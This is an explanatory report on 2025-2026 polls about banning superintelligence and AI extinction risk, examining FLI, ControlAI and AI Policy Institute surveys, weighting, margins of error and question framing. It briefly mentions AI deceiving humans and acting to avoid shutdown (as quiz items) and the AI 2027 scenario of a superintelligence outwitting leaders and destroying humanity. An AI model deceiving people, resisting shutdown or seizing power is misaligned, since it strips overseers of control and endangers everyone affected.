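# Public opinion in 2025 on banning superintelligence and on the risk of human extinction from AI

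## The campaigns of 2025 and how to read a poll

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human performance on almost all mental tasks. No such system existed in 2025, but several AI companies had said they intended to build one. Throughout the year, campaign groups in Britain and the United States urged governments to forbid, delay or regulate it. Much of their case rested on extinction risk, the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Pollsters asked the public whether they wanted a ban and whether they feared extinction. The share who did ranged from about one in ten to about two in three, depending on who answered and how the question was worded.

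Pollsters use different names for the technology. YouGov, polling for the British campaign group ControlAI, asked about "smarter-than-human" AI. The firm Bryson Gillette, polling for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked about "superhuman AI". Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that respondents read a definition close to the one above, with examples such as scientific discoveries that no human researcher could make. They also read a description of "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous AI that matches skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Someone may welcome expert-level AI and reject superhuman AI, so a poll result about one should not be read as a result about the other.

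### Regulation, pauses and bans

Regulation lets development continue under rules, such as safety tests before release. ControlAI asked British lawmakers only for regulation. Its *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but ends by calling for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

A pause temporarily stops some AI development. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised an open letter asking developers to pause work on AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that over 33,700 people signed it.

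A conditional ban forbids development until someone shows that stated conditions hold. It has no end date, and the burden of proof falls on those who want to build. A permanent ban forbids development for good. In practice, people will see a conditional ban as a long pause if they expect proof of safety within five years, and as permanent if they think such proof is impossible.

Campaigners disagree about the word "ban". The computer scientist Stuart Russell signed FLI's call for a prohibition in October 2025 but described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The news site Transformer used "ban" in its headline about the same text. A percentage "for a ban" is therefore hard to interpret without the question's wording.

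### The year's public campaigning

ControlAI started in Britain with private briefings, which it dates from November 2024, though lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* puts the first approaches to parliamentarians in December. The campaign went public on 6 February 2025, when Perrigo's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (2025) reported in *Time* that 16 lawmakers had signed a statement calling for new laws, and gave the results of a mid-January YouGov poll of 2,344 adults. By 9 December more than 100 parliamentarians had joined, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025).

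They had backed regulation, but ControlAI's own aim goes further. It later drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in Parliament. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills brought by individual members without government backing very rarely become law.

Most of this effort went into reaching politicians. For the wider public, ControlAI (2026) counts 14 videos made with online creators who together have more than 20 million subscribers, and more than 160,000 messages from constituents to British and American lawmakers. Neither figure measures how many adults heard the argument, because subscribers may not watch the videos and one person can send several messages.

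On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group in Berkeley, published *AI 2027*, a dated, step-by-step story in which unchecked development produces a superintelligence that outwits world leaders and destroys humanity. Antoine Buteau's *AI 2027 is a scenario, not a prediction* gives the date and the five authors, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Kokotajlo told the New York Times, in an article reprinted as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), that AI agents would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview that May, that the psychologist Gary Marcus dismissed it as a "work of fiction", and that Kokotajlo has since changed his forecast to later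 dates. *AI 2027* was meant to provoke discussion and had no petition attached.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone and call for an immediate halt to its development. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced the book's release on 16 September in the United States and two days later in Britain (*"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!*, 2025). Of the year's campaigns, this one aimed most openly at mass opinion. MIRI wanted to get people talking, "not just policymakers and technical folks, but everyone".

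FLI launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October. The institute's website now carries the press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, under the date 27 March 2026, but Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, reported the launch in Fortune on the October morning itself. The text is one sentence long. In Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which should be "not lifted before there is" agreement of two sorts:

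1. among scientists, a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it "safely and controllably";
2. among citizens at large, "strong public buy-in".

This conditional ban is unusual because its second condition makes public opinion part of the test for lifting it. The signatories did not specify how to measure buy-in. Signing also does not commit a person to believing in extinction from AI. A paragraph of context above the text lists economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and threats to national security alongside "potential human extinction".

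More than 1,000 people had signed at launch. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists signatories from a wide political range, including Donald Trump's former strategist Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The article discloses FLI's donations to the site's publisher. The count later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, and an undated copy of the Statement's page shows 71,390, of which 5,000 came through a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

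The order of events limits what the polls can show. YouGov's survey, which included a question on extinction, ran from 14 to 16 August, before the book and the Statement came out. Bryson Gillette interviewed its respondents between 29 September and 5 October, after the book's release but before the Statement's, so their answers were not a response to the Statement. FLI published the results on 19 October in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

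### Samples, weights and margins of error

A petition records only the people who agree with it, so the number of signatures cannot show what share of the public agrees. A pollster needs a sample that resembles the population to estimate that share.

The soundest method is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. A pollster might draw home addresses at random and then try repeatedly to reach the people who live there. This is slow and expensive. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that only 18% of 112 studies of opinion on AI used probability samples. Another 39% recruited people online and adjusted the sample to look more like the population, and 43% recruited online without adjustment. The studies date from 2014 to 2023 and academics wrote most of them, so the proportions may not hold for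 the commercial polls of 2025.

Many commercial pollsters use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys. They pick a sample from the pool and weight it, counting some people's answers more heavily than others' to correct a known imbalance. Of the 1,128 adult citizens in YouGov's August survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 488 (43%) were men. Men make up nearly half of the population, so the average man's answer had to count for somewhat more than one answer and the average woman's for somewhat less. YouGov also weighted for age, race, education, region, past votes and party allegiance. The weights ran from 0.052 to 5.115, so the most heavily weighted person counted about 98 times as much as the most lightly weighted.

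Weighting corrects only the imbalances that the pollster measures. If people who join online panels are more at ease with technology than other people of the same age, education and politics, their answers will misrepresent public opinion on AI, and weighting by those traits won't correct the error. Bryson Gillette reached people by text message as well as through a panel, and describes all its respondents as randomly selected. But a random draw from a panel or a set of phone numbers excludes anyone on neither, and people who answer an unexpected text message may differ from those who ignore it.

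The margin of error states how far chance alone is likely to have moved a percentage. At the usual 95% confidence level, the simple formula for a sample of *n* people is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share giving a certain answer. Pollsters normally quote the figure for *p* = 0.5, where the margin is widest. For 1,128 people this comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,128) = 0.029, or ±2.9 percentage points.

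YouGov published a margin of ±3.8. The difference comes from the weights. When a few people count four or five times over, the result depends heavily on who those few happen to be, and the sample behaves like a smaller one. A standard approximation multiplies the variance (the square of the statistical error) by one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation, when their average is one. YouGov gives that standard deviation as 0.851:

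- 1 + 0.851² = 1.72, the factor by which uneven weights inflate the variance;
- √1.72 = 1.31, the factor by which they widen the margin;
- 2.9 × 1.31 = 3.8, the published figure.

In effect YouGov had the precision of about 650 equally weighted people.

FLI's survey of 2,000 people has a stated margin of error of ±2.2 percentage points. That figure comes from the simple formula, which does not correct for weighting, although Bryson Gillette did weight the sample. With weights as uneven as YouGov's, the margin would have been ±2.9 points. The difference is too small to overturn any large majority, but the stated margin makes the survey look more precise relative to YouGov's than it was.

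Margins of error are larger for subgroups. YouGov's August sample had 216 people aged 65 and over, and the corrected margin for that group is almost ±9 points. Changes between polls are also less certain than the individual results. If two polls each have a margin of ±3.8 points, the difference between them has a margin of about ±5.4, so a four-point rise could easily be chance. All these margins are calculated as if the weighted panel were a random sample. They leave out errors from the wording of a question or from who agreed to take part, which are often larger.

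On 5 September 2025, Live Science, a science news website, invited its readers to vote on whether AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. Its article *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reported 1,787 responses: 46% for stopping AI development now, 30% for delaying it until proper safeguards exist, 9% for the view that the benefits outweigh the risks, and 5% for the view that AI will never get that far. These readers had come to a page about AI and decided for themselves whether to vote, and nobody weighted the result, so it describes only the people who voted. The margin of error from the simple formula, ±2.3 points, is therefore meaningless here, even though it is smaller than YouGov's. YouGov's panellists had also volunteered, but for surveys in general, and YouGov chose which of them to approach. The 46% also chose an answer about stopping *AI development*,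 which is much broader than superintelligence.

### Answers from people with no settled view

Even a perfect sample can mislead if the question pushes people towards one answer. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents. Some people agree out of politeness, others because it takes less effort than thinking of an objection, and a statement in favour of something tends to bring to mind the reasons for it. The effect is strongest where people know least, and it can favour either side. "Do you support a ban on superintelligence?" and "Do you support building superintelligence to cure diseases?" might each draw more support than the same policy would get in a straight choice between the two.

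Few people had a settled view of superintelligence in 2025. In YouGov's August survey, 40% said they understood the issues surrounding AI "not very much" or "not at all". Yet only 3% answered "don't know" when YouGov asked how positive or negative they felt about it, though a third chose the neutral option. People who agree to a survey expect to answer its questions, and when they have no ready opinion they form one from whatever comes to mind, such as a film, a headline, a chatbot's mistake or the description they have just read. ControlAI publicises polls in which most Britons favour outlawing smarter-than-human AI, but it also holds that most of the public is still unaware of extinction risk. Both can be true only if many of those Britons first encountered the issue in the poll question. Such answers are sincere but easy to change, because a different description would have brought different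 things to mind.

The impression a poll gives also depends on the answer options and on which part of the result is quoted. In a 2023 British government survey cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 28% thought that AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought the reverse, and 43% said the risks and benefits were equal. Quoting only the first two figures makes the public look pessimistic by two to one and leaves out the largest group.

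FLI's survey contains a pattern that acquiescence would explain. Bryson Gillette asked people separately whether they supported each of several approaches to advanced AI, and grouped them by how well they knew what current AI can do. Among those who knew least, the two most popular approaches were heavily regulated development and an immediate pause. But 39% of this group also supported *unrestricted* development, making it one of the most supportive groups, along with technology workers and daily AI users. The group may simply have been divided, but it may also have included a fair number of people who said yes to most of what they read.

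## Polls commissioned by campaign groups

FLI published its survey three days before the Statement on Superintelligence, and journalists covered the two together. The survey's best-known result is that 64% of American adults opposed building superhuman AI, at least for now. ControlAI had reported a similar figure for Britain in February. The AI Policy Institute, an American organisation that polls voters on AI rules, asked about a ban in January 2025 and again in June 2026. All three found majorities for some kind of prohibition, but they offered respondents different alternatives, and the size of the majority depends heavily on those alternatives.

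### What FLI's respondents read and answered

Bryson Gillette described superhuman AI to respondents as having six abilities, including improving itself and planning well enough to outmanoeuvre human organisations. It also told them that Meta and OpenAI intended to build such systems, and that many AI researchers thought the step up from expert-level AI might take only months or weeks. The description ended with the "enormous benefits" that proponents expect and the "extreme risks" that critics warn of.

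That ending is even-handed. The sentence about months or weeks is less so, because respondents weren't shown the views of researchers who expect a slower change, and a sudden jump is one of the more alarming parts of the case against superintelligence. The sentence doesn't seem to have persuaded many people, though, since few respondents thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

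Respondents then said how each technology should be developed, with answers ranging from "never" to "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette classed people as "not bought in" if they chose "never" or wanted development only after someone had confirmed that the technology could be controlled and made safe. It classed them as "bought in" if they chose normal business processes or the fastest possible development, and most of the others as "ambiguous".

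| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once confirmed controllable and safe | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Bought in | 17% | 16% |

About 4% fell into none of these groups for either technology. The executive summary gives the "bought in" share for expert-level AI as just under one in ten, but the detailed results give 17%, so "ten" is probably a mistake for "five".

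Total opposition was only seven points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI (64% compared with 57%), but the opposition differed more in firmness. Nearly twice as many people said "never" about superhuman AI, and fewer said they would accept it once it was shown to be safe.

### What the 64% and the 5% leave out

The 64% figure is a fair count of people who would not want a company to build superhuman AI today. If scientists one day declared it safe and people kept to their answers, 30% would still object, but the other 34% of people, who set a condition, might accept it. So might the 16% whose views were ambiguous and the 16% who were in favor, which brings the total to 66%. A group that wanted to build superintelligence could therefore use the same table to report that two-thirds of Americans do not rule it out.

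In FLI's press release, Hardin described the whole 64% as wanting development to wait for "scientific agreement" on safety, and did not mention that some of them had said "never". Fortune (2025) repeated this combined figure, while Transformer reported the 30% and the 34% separately. Combining them hides the strongest opposition in the survey, but makes the result sound much more like the Statement. The answer that respondents chose did not mention scientists or the Statement's other condition, strong public buy-in, so the survey cannot show how many people support the Statement's full terms.

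In the poll, 67% of respondents thought superhuman AI would be developed, and only 23% thought something would prevent it. Since 64% were against building it now, at least 31% of the sample must have opposed building it now but still expected it to be developed.

The other headline figure was 5%, the share who wanted development "as quickly as possible". The Future of Life Institute described these people as the only supporters of "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". FLI's president, Max Tegmark, turned the figure round in Hardin's press release: "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". For superhuman AI, the 95% breaks down roughly as follows:

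- 64% who said never, or only once it is safe;
- 16% whom Bryson Gillette called ambiguous;
- 11% who were bought in but did not choose the fastest option, which leaves normal business processes;
- 4% in none of the groups.

The 11% who were content to leave development to ordinary commerce arguably chose a better description of the status quo in 2025 than "as quickly as possible", because ordinary commerce involves competition between companies. If both answers count as support for the status quo, the total is 16%, about three times the published figure. Tegmark's sentence can still be defended, because a race is about speed and someone can want superhuman AI without wanting companies to hurry.

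Two-thirds of the ambiguous group used AI tools at least monthly. Bryson Gillette found that its members wanted national regulators to decide how superhuman AI is developed, but were willing to leave the decision to technology companies for expert-level AI. Many of them probably expected development to go ahead under supervision, so the group doesn't seem to be made up of unstated opponents either. The survey supports the claim that most Americans opposed building superhuman AI under the conditions of late 2025 and about one in six favoured it, but not the claim that 95% opposed it.

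### Good reasons on both sides

A majority accepted each of the six listed benefits of superhuman AI as a good reason to build it, ranging from 53% for expanding human capabilities and consciousness to 67% for solving major scientific challenges. The share for ending disease, ageing and death was 58%. A majority also accepted each of the six listed risks as a good reason not to build it, including 66% for human extinction.

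In the sample, 67% accepted the scientific benefits as a good reason and 66% accepted the danger of extinction as one, so at least 33% must have accepted both. Someone can consider a reason good and still think it is outweighed, so neither figure measures overall support for superintelligence or opposition to it.

The Future of Life Institute reported that extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power were the leading reasons against developing superhuman AI. The ranking is weak evidence, because all six risks scored between 61% and 66%, and the top five were within two points of each other. Respondents seem to have objected to superhuman AI in general, without singling out extinction.

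The scale may have confused some people. Respondents rated each risk from a "very good" to a "very bad" reason *not* to develop the technology. Between 22% and 24% called each of the six risks from superhuman AI a bad reason, whether the risk was extinction or a change in human values. Some of them may have meant that the outcome, such as extinction, would be bad. If so, the survey understates how many people saw these risks as good reasons not to develop the technology.

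### Support for incompatible approaches

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) got its most favourable figures from a separate set of questions, in which respondents rated several approaches to advanced AI one at a time. FLI reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed it, while 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. It is a coincidence that 64% also opposed superhuman AI in a different question, as the pause question was about advanced AI in general.

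At least 37% of respondents supported both pausing development and letting it continue slowly, two policies that a government cannot combine. Regulation like that for medicines was about as popular as heavy regulation, and regulation like that for software came third overall. In the United States, a new drug needs a regulator's approval before it can be sold, but most software does not. Software-style regulation was the most popular approach among men and in households earning over $100,000.

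Respondents could approve of every approach because they did not have to choose between them. Some may have thought any regulation would be better than the current situation, while others may have tended to agree with whatever they were asked. The low-knowledge group's answers offer a rough way to distinguish these explanations. In that group, 39% backed unrestricted development, but only 23% chose one of the two "bought in" answers when they had to pick a single position on superhuman AI. So at least some of the 39% approved of unrestricted development without preferring it.

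People who knew least were the least likely to accept each of the twelve risks across the two technologies as a reason against building AI, and were below average in accepting most of the benefits as reasons for it. Simple yes-saying would have raised their scores on both. Only 48% of them accepted extinction as a good reason to hold back, against 79% of those who knew most. They seem more likely to have lacked a firm opinion and chosen the middle of the scale. Part of their support for unrestricted development was probably sincere, because technology companies were their first choice to decide whether and how to build advanced AI. Yes-saying may have inflated the approval ratings, but it cannot explain the survey results as a whole. It also has less influence on the 64%, because that question asked people to choose between positions.

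### Do people who know more want more caution?

Better-informed respondents were more opposed, which is FLI's best answer to the charge that people were merely reacting to a new idea. Bryson Gillette asked whether current AI could do various things, from recommending films to running a successful company, and scored the answers out of 16. The high-knowledge group was the 24% of adults who got at least 12 right, and the low-knowledge group was the 15% who got 7 or fewer right.

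| View of superhuman AI | High knowledge | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not bought in | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Ambiguous | 13% | 16% | 20% |
| Bought in | 13% | 15% | 23% |

The majority against superhuman AI was largest among the people who knew most. If it came only from ignorance or surprise, it should have been smallest among them. This is evidence that the opposition is more than a product of the questionnaire.

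However, the quiz partly measured worry about AI. Bryson Gillette counted deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down among the things AI can already do, and fewer than half of respondents got either right. Someone who has read campaign material about dangerous AI would be more likely both to know these facts and to favour a ban. This slant probably explains only part of the difference between the groups, because the other questions didn't share it and a person could reach the high group without getting these two right. Age may explain some of the rest. In the high group, 47% were 55 or over, an age group that made up a large part of the opposition to superhuman AI, while the low group was younger.

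Other measures of knowledge gave the opposite result. Among adults who rated their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of those who work in AI. More than a third of supporters of superhuman AI claimed advanced or expert knowledge. Some of them may have overrated themselves, and AI workers have an interest in the industry's growth, but they also know things that a 16-question quiz would miss. The safest conclusion is that caution rose with knowledge of what AI can do and fell with professional or daily involvement in it.

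### ControlAI's British polls

YouGov questioned 2,344 British adults online for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports 60% support for prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, 63% for prohibiting AI that could improve itself repeatedly, and 75% for prohibiting AI that could break out of the environment in which its developers run it.

Some forms of regulation were more popular than any of these bans. Testing by the government's AI Safety Institute had 82% support, as did making companies legally liable for harm. The most popular proposal, with 87% support, was a law that Perrigo describes as requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. At least 27% of the sample must have backed that law without backing a ban on smarter-than-human AI. The difference matters because the law would still let companies build any system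 in private, and people who fear losing control of a superintelligence worry about the building stage.

ControlAI's summary gives the share in favour of each proposal, but not the questions, the answer options or the share opposed. If 60% were in favour, the summary would not show whether another 35% were against or did not know. The missing question wording matters most for the 73% whom ControlAI reports as favouring "halting the quick development of superintelligence", which could mean stopping development or only slowing it. Someone who only wants it slowed could still be happy for superintelligence to arrive in 2060.

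YouGov had asked about similar ideas for ControlAI on 18 and 19 October 2023, and those results support the milder reading. In the group's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), 74% agreed that public policy should aim to stop AI from *rapidly* gaining superhuman abilities, while 60% agreed that it should prevent AI from gaining them at all. Support for an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI was also 60%.

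British support for preventing or banning the technology was 60% in both October 2023 and January 2025. The questions covered slightly different things (a policy goal, a treaty and a legal prohibition), so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, these polls show no sign that British opinion hardened over those 15 months. Both polls came before ControlAI's public campaign, so they provide a rough baseline for judging its effect.

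In the 2023 results, 57% supported slowing the growth of AI's capabilities and 24% opposed it. Slightly more people supported preventing superhuman AI altogether, even though that is the more drastic policy. People may have heard "slowing" as a threat to the tools they already used and "superhuman" as a threat to themselves. If so, they were responding more to how the technology was described than to how strict the policy was.

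When YouGov asked whether companies should have to register large training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, 74% agreed, 8% disagreed and 18% did not know. ControlAI was encouraged by how few people answered "don't know" and saw the result as a deliberate endorsement of a technical measure. It seems unlikely, though, that three-quarters of British adults had a view on training runs in 2023. Many were probably expressing a general wish for somebody to oversee AI companies, which is a genuine but much vaguer opinion.

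Americans polled by the AI Policy Institute were more likely to support delaying superhuman AI than banning it by treaty. According to PauseAI, a campaign group that keeps a list of such polls, they supported preventing AI from *quickly* reaching superhuman capabilities by 70% to 14%, and a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI by 49% to 20%. About 31% took neither side on the treaty, compared with about 16% on the delay. The lower support for a treaty may reflect American attitudes to international agreements as much as attitudes to AI.

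### The AI Policy Institute and the choice of alternatives

ControlAI asked respondents about a ban on its own, whereas the AI Policy Institute asked its respondents to choose between policies. The institute's first poll of 2025 surveyed 1,228 people from 19 to 21 January, according to its *AIPI Toplines* (2025). Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% preferred mandatory safety measures, under which a government board would approve advanced models before release, while 7% preferred no regulation and 20% were unsure. When the choice was between a ban and no regulation, more people chose the ban.

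In a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, the answers depended heavily on that pairing. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the options. Under the ban, building AI "more powerful than those currently in existence" would be illegal "for the time being", until research proved that such systems would be safe. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models. Under no regulation, the law would hold users responsible for illegal acts and place no further duties on AI developers.

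| Alternatives offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% guardrails, 21% ban |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation |

Support for a nearly identical ban fell from 63% to 21% when guardrails were offered as an option. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that support for a ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". Its results on data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, fit that reading. A ban on new local data centres had 57% support when the alternative was a centre with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative was a centre with guardrails.

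The institute's conclusion is sound for about 40% of voters, but the guardrails option had an advantage because its description included guardrails to stop AI from "evading human control". Many supporters of a ban want one because they doubt that anybody knows how to do this. A voter who believed the description could have the main benefit of a ban without giving anything up, and would have little reason to choose the ban. The institute says its central questions present regulation with the counterargument attached, but the published wording of these three contains no argument against guardrails, such as cost or delay.

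The ban in these questions also differs from a ban on superintelligence. It covers any system more powerful than those of June 2026, which would include the next ordinary version of a chatbot. Someone could oppose that and still want to ban AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything, so the 21% does not measure support for banning superintelligence and does not refute FLI's 64%.

The institute's two polls also cannot establish a trend. Support for safety rules over no regulation rose from 73% in 2025 to 78% in 2026, but only the 2025 version of the rules required approval from a government board, and the 2026 poll sampled likely voters.

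### Agreeing with a statement

In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute also asked about superintelligence without using the term. It found that 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them. This is the highest support any of the three groups has published for holding back smarter-than-human AI.

Voters saw no opposing argument, and they had just responded to another statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI. It would be odd for the 84% who agreed with that statement to then reject a request for a demonstration of control. Elsewhere in the survey, the institute presented arguments from supporters and critics before asking for a view, and support was lower, at 59% for government safety testing and 55% for shared international standards. Because the policies differ,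 the gap between these results and the 82% is only weak evidence of how a counterargument might affect support. The 82% is also compatible with preferring guardrails to a ban, because a voter may believe that guardrails would provide the control.

*AI Principles* (2026), FLI's follow-up poll, used the same format. On 19 and 20 February 2026, 1,004 likely voters rated a sentence that repeats the Statement on Superintelligence almost word for word. The sentence calls for prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, "with strong public support". Of those polled, 45% strongly agreed, 24% somewhat agreed, 24% were not sure and 9% disagreed.

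The difference between this 69% and the 64% of the previous autumn doesn't show that support grew after the Statement, because the two polls are not comparable. Bryson Gillette sampled all adults, who chose from a range of positions, while respondents in the February poll were likely voters who accepted or rejected a single statement. The February poll's margin of error was ±4.7 points. The earlier respondents had read a definition of superhuman AI, but the published February questionnaire has no definition of superintelligence before this question.

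Before answering the question about superintelligence, voters chose one statement from each of six pairs. In each pair, one statement favoured human control, shared benefits or accountability, and the other favoured speed and light rules. In the last pair, 80% chose the statement that began "AI should serve people, not replace them". Voters then rated two principles about keeping humans in charge. By the time they reached the superintelligence question, they had on average endorsed human control many times, and people generally like their answers to be consistent.

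Even so, 24% were unsure about the prohibition, compared with about 14% for each of the neighbouring principles on human control of AI and a shutdown mechanism. Strong agreement was also more than 20 points lower for the prohibition. Respondents hesitated over the ban after several minutes of agreeing with FLI's values, so a tendency to say yes is a poor explanation for the whole 69%. The result also suggests that perhaps a quarter of likely voters had not made up their minds about the Statement's central demand.

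### How sponsors influence what people hear

Each group published results that suit its policy. FLI wants a prohibition, and reported that most people oppose building superhuman AI before it is safe. The AI Policy Institute reported that voters prefer safeguards to both a ban and unrestricted development. Its director, Daniel Colson, had earlier told TIME that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option". In early 2025 ControlAI was asking Parliament for binding regulation, and it presented its poll, including the 60% who favored a ban, as support for "targeted" regulation.

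Sponsors can influence poll results without being dishonest. They decide which policies to ask about, so a policy that no sponsor favours may never appear. They also decide which drawbacks to mention. The AI Policy Institute asked about a ban without mentioning any, such as delayed medical treatments or a lead for China. FLI did better by asking respondents to rate the benefits of superhuman AI, including an end to disease. Survey results on AI depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, as Dreksler and colleagues point out, and sponsors can influence all three.

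These groups timed their polls to suit their campaigns. ControlAI gave its poll to Perrigo as an exclusive, to appear with the lawmakers' statement just before an international AI summit in Paris. FLI timed its survey for the Statement. For *New Polling*, the AI Policy Institute questioned 2,830 likely voters in ten House districts in January 2026 and presented them as battleground voters in a year of congressional elections. Such polls are partly meant to show politicians what their voters will reward.

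The groups differ most in how much they publish. FLI put Bryson Gillette's full report online, including figures that undercut FLI's own slogans, such as the 16% who were bought in and the majorities who saw good reasons to build superhuman AI. The AI Policy Institute released its complete questions and results. ControlAI's 2025 page provides the least information, giving only the percentages in favour. A sponsor could also withhold a poll with disappointing results. There is no evidence that any of these groups did so, but readers see only the polls that sponsors chose to release.

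The numbers can also change when supporters repeat them. PauseAI lists "over 60%" of Britons as supporting a treaty to ban superintelligence, where ControlAI reported 60%. FLI's own press release dropped the words "or should never be developed" from FLI's result, but PauseAI's list keeps them.

Using an established pollster gives some protection against an unrepresentative sample. YouGov weighted ControlAI's results to represent British adults, and the AI Policy Institute says that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar answers. But because YouGov used identical wording, the repeat tested the institute's panel and couldn't detect slanted questions, which would have biased both polls.

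## Other surveys on slowing, regulating or banning AI

Pollsters with no stake in a ban seldom offered it as an option. News organisations and research institutes mostly asked Americans whether AI should be developed quickly or carefully, and about four in five chose carefully. That majority is larger than the 64% and 60% that FLI and ControlAI reported against superintelligence, but the question was much milder. The Searchlight Institute included a ban alongside less drastic policies, and most people preferred something else.

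### Speed or caution

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, surveyed American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. Another 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

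The sponsor is unlikely to have biased this survey, because an organisation worried about foreign competition has little to gain if the public accepts delay. Gallup also recruits its panel at random, so the survey is closer to a probability sample than most of the campaign polls, which used opt-in panels.

The wording made the cautious answer easy to choose. "Maintaining" rules suggests that they already exist, although the United States had no general federal law on AI safety. Gallup also combined AI safety with data security, so people worried about stolen bank details had as much reason to pick that answer as people worried about losing control of AI. Vigers and Lall note that Gallup did not explore which rules people wanted to keep.

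In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% of the sample must therefore have wanted both the rules and a US lead in AI. Slower development could cause the country to lose that lead, but Gallup did not mention this possibility in its question about rules.

*Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters favoured careful development of AI to manage potential risks to the United States, while 2 in 10 favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm interviewed 1,001 voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, between 12 and 15 December 2025, mostly by phone. The margin of error was ±3 points, too small to put the majority for caution in doubt.

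Fox found voters under 30 more likely than those over 65 to choose caution, which is surprising because older people are usually more worried about AI. When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters in June 2026 whether AI made them more excited or more concerned, 73% of those aged 65 and over were concerned, compared with 41% of those under 35. The mention of China in Fox's question probably explains the reversal, because older voters may dislike AI but worry more about China winning.

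In spring 2025, the Axios Harris 100 poll asked people to make a similar choice, but between priorities for companies. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that people across generations preferred going slowly. In a later academic survey led from Rutgers University, adults questioned online between 5 July and 1 August 2026 faced a firmer choice between strict regulation and minimal regulation that favours innovation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes the sample as non-probability, with quotas and weights to match the population.

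| Survey | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP, April–May 2025 | Maintain safety and data rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Go slowly and get it right first time, even if breakthroughs come later | Go quickly for breakthroughs, even with mistakes | 77% to 23% |
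| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop carefully to manage risks | Develop rapidly to stay ahead of China | About 80% to 20% |
| Rutgers, July–August 2026 | Strict regulation | Minimal regulation for innovation | 59% to 25% |

Support was lowest for "strict regulation", which is a stronger commitment than care or patience. But the surveys differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to that wording.

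None of the four included a ban, so people who wanted to outlaw superintelligence could only choose the cautious option, the same one as people who wanted companies to test their chatbots a little longer. The 80% therefore includes most supporters of a ban but doesn't measure how many there are.

### A ban as one option among several

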